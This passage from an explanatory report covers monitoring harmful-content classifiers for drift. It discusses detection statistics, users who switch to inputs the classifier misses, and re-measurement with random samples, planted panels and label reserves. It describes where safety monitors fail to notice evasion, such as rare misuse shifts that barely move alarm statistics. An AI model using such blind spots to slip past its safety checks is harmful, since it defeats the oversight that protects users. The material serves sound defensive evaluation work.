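Each test stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 inputs of a new type, such as paraphrased harmful requests. The monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with the first 100 or 200, using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic:

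D = the largest value, over all scores s, of |share of recent scores up to s − share of reference scores up to s|

It raised an alarm when D passed a threshold set on streams with no shift. The 800 tests covered every combination of four classifiers, five types of shift, two window sizes and 20 random seeds.

The first alarm came after the shift began in 91.5% of the tests. The success rate was 86.8% when Leong also required the monitor to raise no alarm on a paired stream with no shift. All 106 failures involved false alarms, either before the shift or on the paired stream, and every shifted stream eventually set off an alarm. With the 100-score window, the monitor took about 40 inputs on average to respond.

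Shifts in live traffic would be much harder to detect. The new inputs in the tests were mostly harmful and the earlier ones all harmless, so Leong notes that the tests measure how well the monitor detects a constructed change in scores, not lost accuracy. In a simulated stream, new inputs had to make up 20% of the traffic before the monitor detected 80% of shifts. Misuse is only 0.2% of the invented service's traffic, so a complete change in the scores of misuse cases could move D by at most 0.002, far below the alarm threshold of 0.29 in one of Leong's set-ups.

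More varied harmless traffic can also raise a classifier's false-alarm rate. DeBERTa's rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% on harmless prompts from five sources, including code and creative writing. Recalibrating the threshold on representative mixed traffic lowered it to 2.6%.

Leong also tried a method for adapting the classifiers' answers after an alarm. It outputs "harmless", "harmful" or both, and is designed to include the right answer 90% of the time. It reweights old labelled examples to resemble the new inputs, much as the team reweighted by language. This failed without warning for three of the four classifiers, because the software could separate old inputs from new ones perfectly and so gave every old example the same minimum weight.

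Compressing the data to 32 dimensions helped on the one type of shift where Leong tested it. The share of answers that included the correct label rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3 and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. But the method can answer "both", which always includes the correct label, and Leong didn't measure how often it did so.

The flag rate is also a poor warning that traffic has changed. When other languages grow to half of the invented service's misuse, the flag rate falls only from 1.16% to 1.14%. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, instead used a classifier's internal activations to estimate the chance that each verdict was wrong. They gradually added ten new categories of harm, one at a time, to traffic screened by Llama Guard 3. An alarm based on these estimates went off in all 100 runs, but only after the new category had reached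 a median of 11.5% of traffic, which would be 115,000 conversations on the invented service.

Monitoring each type of harm separately may help. In a set of news comments, *DriftGuard* (2026) found that signals of identity-based harm changed even when a monitor of overall drift raised no alert.

### Users who adapt

People who misuse a service may give up when their requests are blocked, or they may switch to inputs that the classifier flags less often. If many switch, a recall estimate from an earlier sample will overstate the classifier's current recall.

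Suppose each misuse case on the invented service comes from a different person. Each month, a quarter of the people caught on inputs where recall is 90% switch to inputs where it is 50%, and everyone else continues as before.

| Month | Cases where recall is 90% | Cases where recall is 50% | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,600 | 400 | 82% |
| 2 | 1,240 | 760 | 75% |
| 3 | 961 | 1,039 | 69% |
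| 4 | 745 | 1,255 | 65% |

By the fourth month, the first month's estimate is 17 points too high, although the classifier hasn't changed. If this trend continued, overall recall would approach 50%. The lowest recall among the input types that people can easily switch to is therefore a more cautious forecast than the average recall.

If a quarter of all the people caught gave up instead, recall would also fall slightly, to 81%, but misses would fall from 360 to 299. A team should therefore track the estimated number of misses as well as recall. People probably adapt faster to live blocks than to flags for later review, because a block shows them that the classifier reacted.

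*Before the Outrage* (2025), a survey of research on predicting antisocial behaviour online, warns that models built on static datasets lose accuracy quickly as behaviour changes. Regular retraining can help. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) tested detectors on ten months of time-stamped interactions. A detector that started with one month of human labels and then retrained on its own labels matched one trained on real labels throughout. But a team still needs labels that don't come from the detector to measure its recall.

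### Measuring again

A team can repeat its measurements in three ways. The table shows roughly how soon each would reveal a change on the invented service.

| Change | Rolling random sample | Fixed panel of planted cases | Reserve of labels for new input types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other languages grow to half of misuse | Nine or ten months | Never | Only if someone notices the growth |
| A new model version lowers recall | Months, unless the drop is very large | The same day | Unlikely to help |
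| A new kind of misuse appears | Months, unless it is common | Never | Days, once someone notices the new inputs |

For the rolling sample, experts read 5,000 random unflagged conversations every month. This can reveal a rise in misses from any cause, but it is slow because misses are rare. When recall falls from 82% to 70%, the experts find 3.0 misses a month on average, up from 1.8. Even if the team knew the old rate exactly, it would need nine or ten months for an 80% chance of detecting the rise. Neyman allocation could cut this to about three months, if the second score picks out the new misses as well as it did the old ones.

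Adding machine labels to true labels can help a monitor detect a rise in errors slightly sooner. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combined one true label with 15 machine-labelled cases at each time step. In a test on images, the average error rate passed its limit at step 600. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with step 800 when it used true labels alone. A monitor with no true labels never raised an alarm.

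For the fixed panel, the team runs the same planted cases through the system after every update, so any difference in the results must come from the system. The paired test described earlier works here too, and 400 cases can be enough to detect a five-point drop.

A panel is especially useful for a classifier that reads another model's internal activations, because updating that model changes the classifier's input. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, trained toxicity classifiers on such data and then altered the data slightly. The AUC fell from about 0.85 to 0.50, which is no better than chance, while average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. The alterations were artificial, and a real update could lower the AUC by more or less. A panel would reveal the drop, whereas average confidence might not.

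A panel can't reveal a change in what users do. In the language example, it would go on showing 90% and 50%.

The reserve is a few hundred labels that the team keeps for unfamiliar inputs, such as those that arrive with a new product feature. Suppose 10,000 unflagged conversations are of a new type and 2% of them are misuse. The monthly random sample would include about 50 of these conversations, with a 36% chance that none of them are misuse. If the team used 300 reserve labels on the new type, it would find about six cases of misuse, and almost certainly at least one.

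Sandoval and Topcu tested a similar reserve, in which each alarm led to an audit of 300 labels and, if necessary, up to three more audits. Using these labels to update the software that corrects the classifier's verdicts restored performance to within five points of its earlier level in 79 of 100 simulated shifts. They also ran five longer tests, in which new categories of harm arrived one after another. Two of these ended with a category that never set off the alarm, so no audit checked whether the classifier was missing harm. A team whose reserve depends on alarms therefore still needs the random sample, which experts read even when nothing looks wrong.
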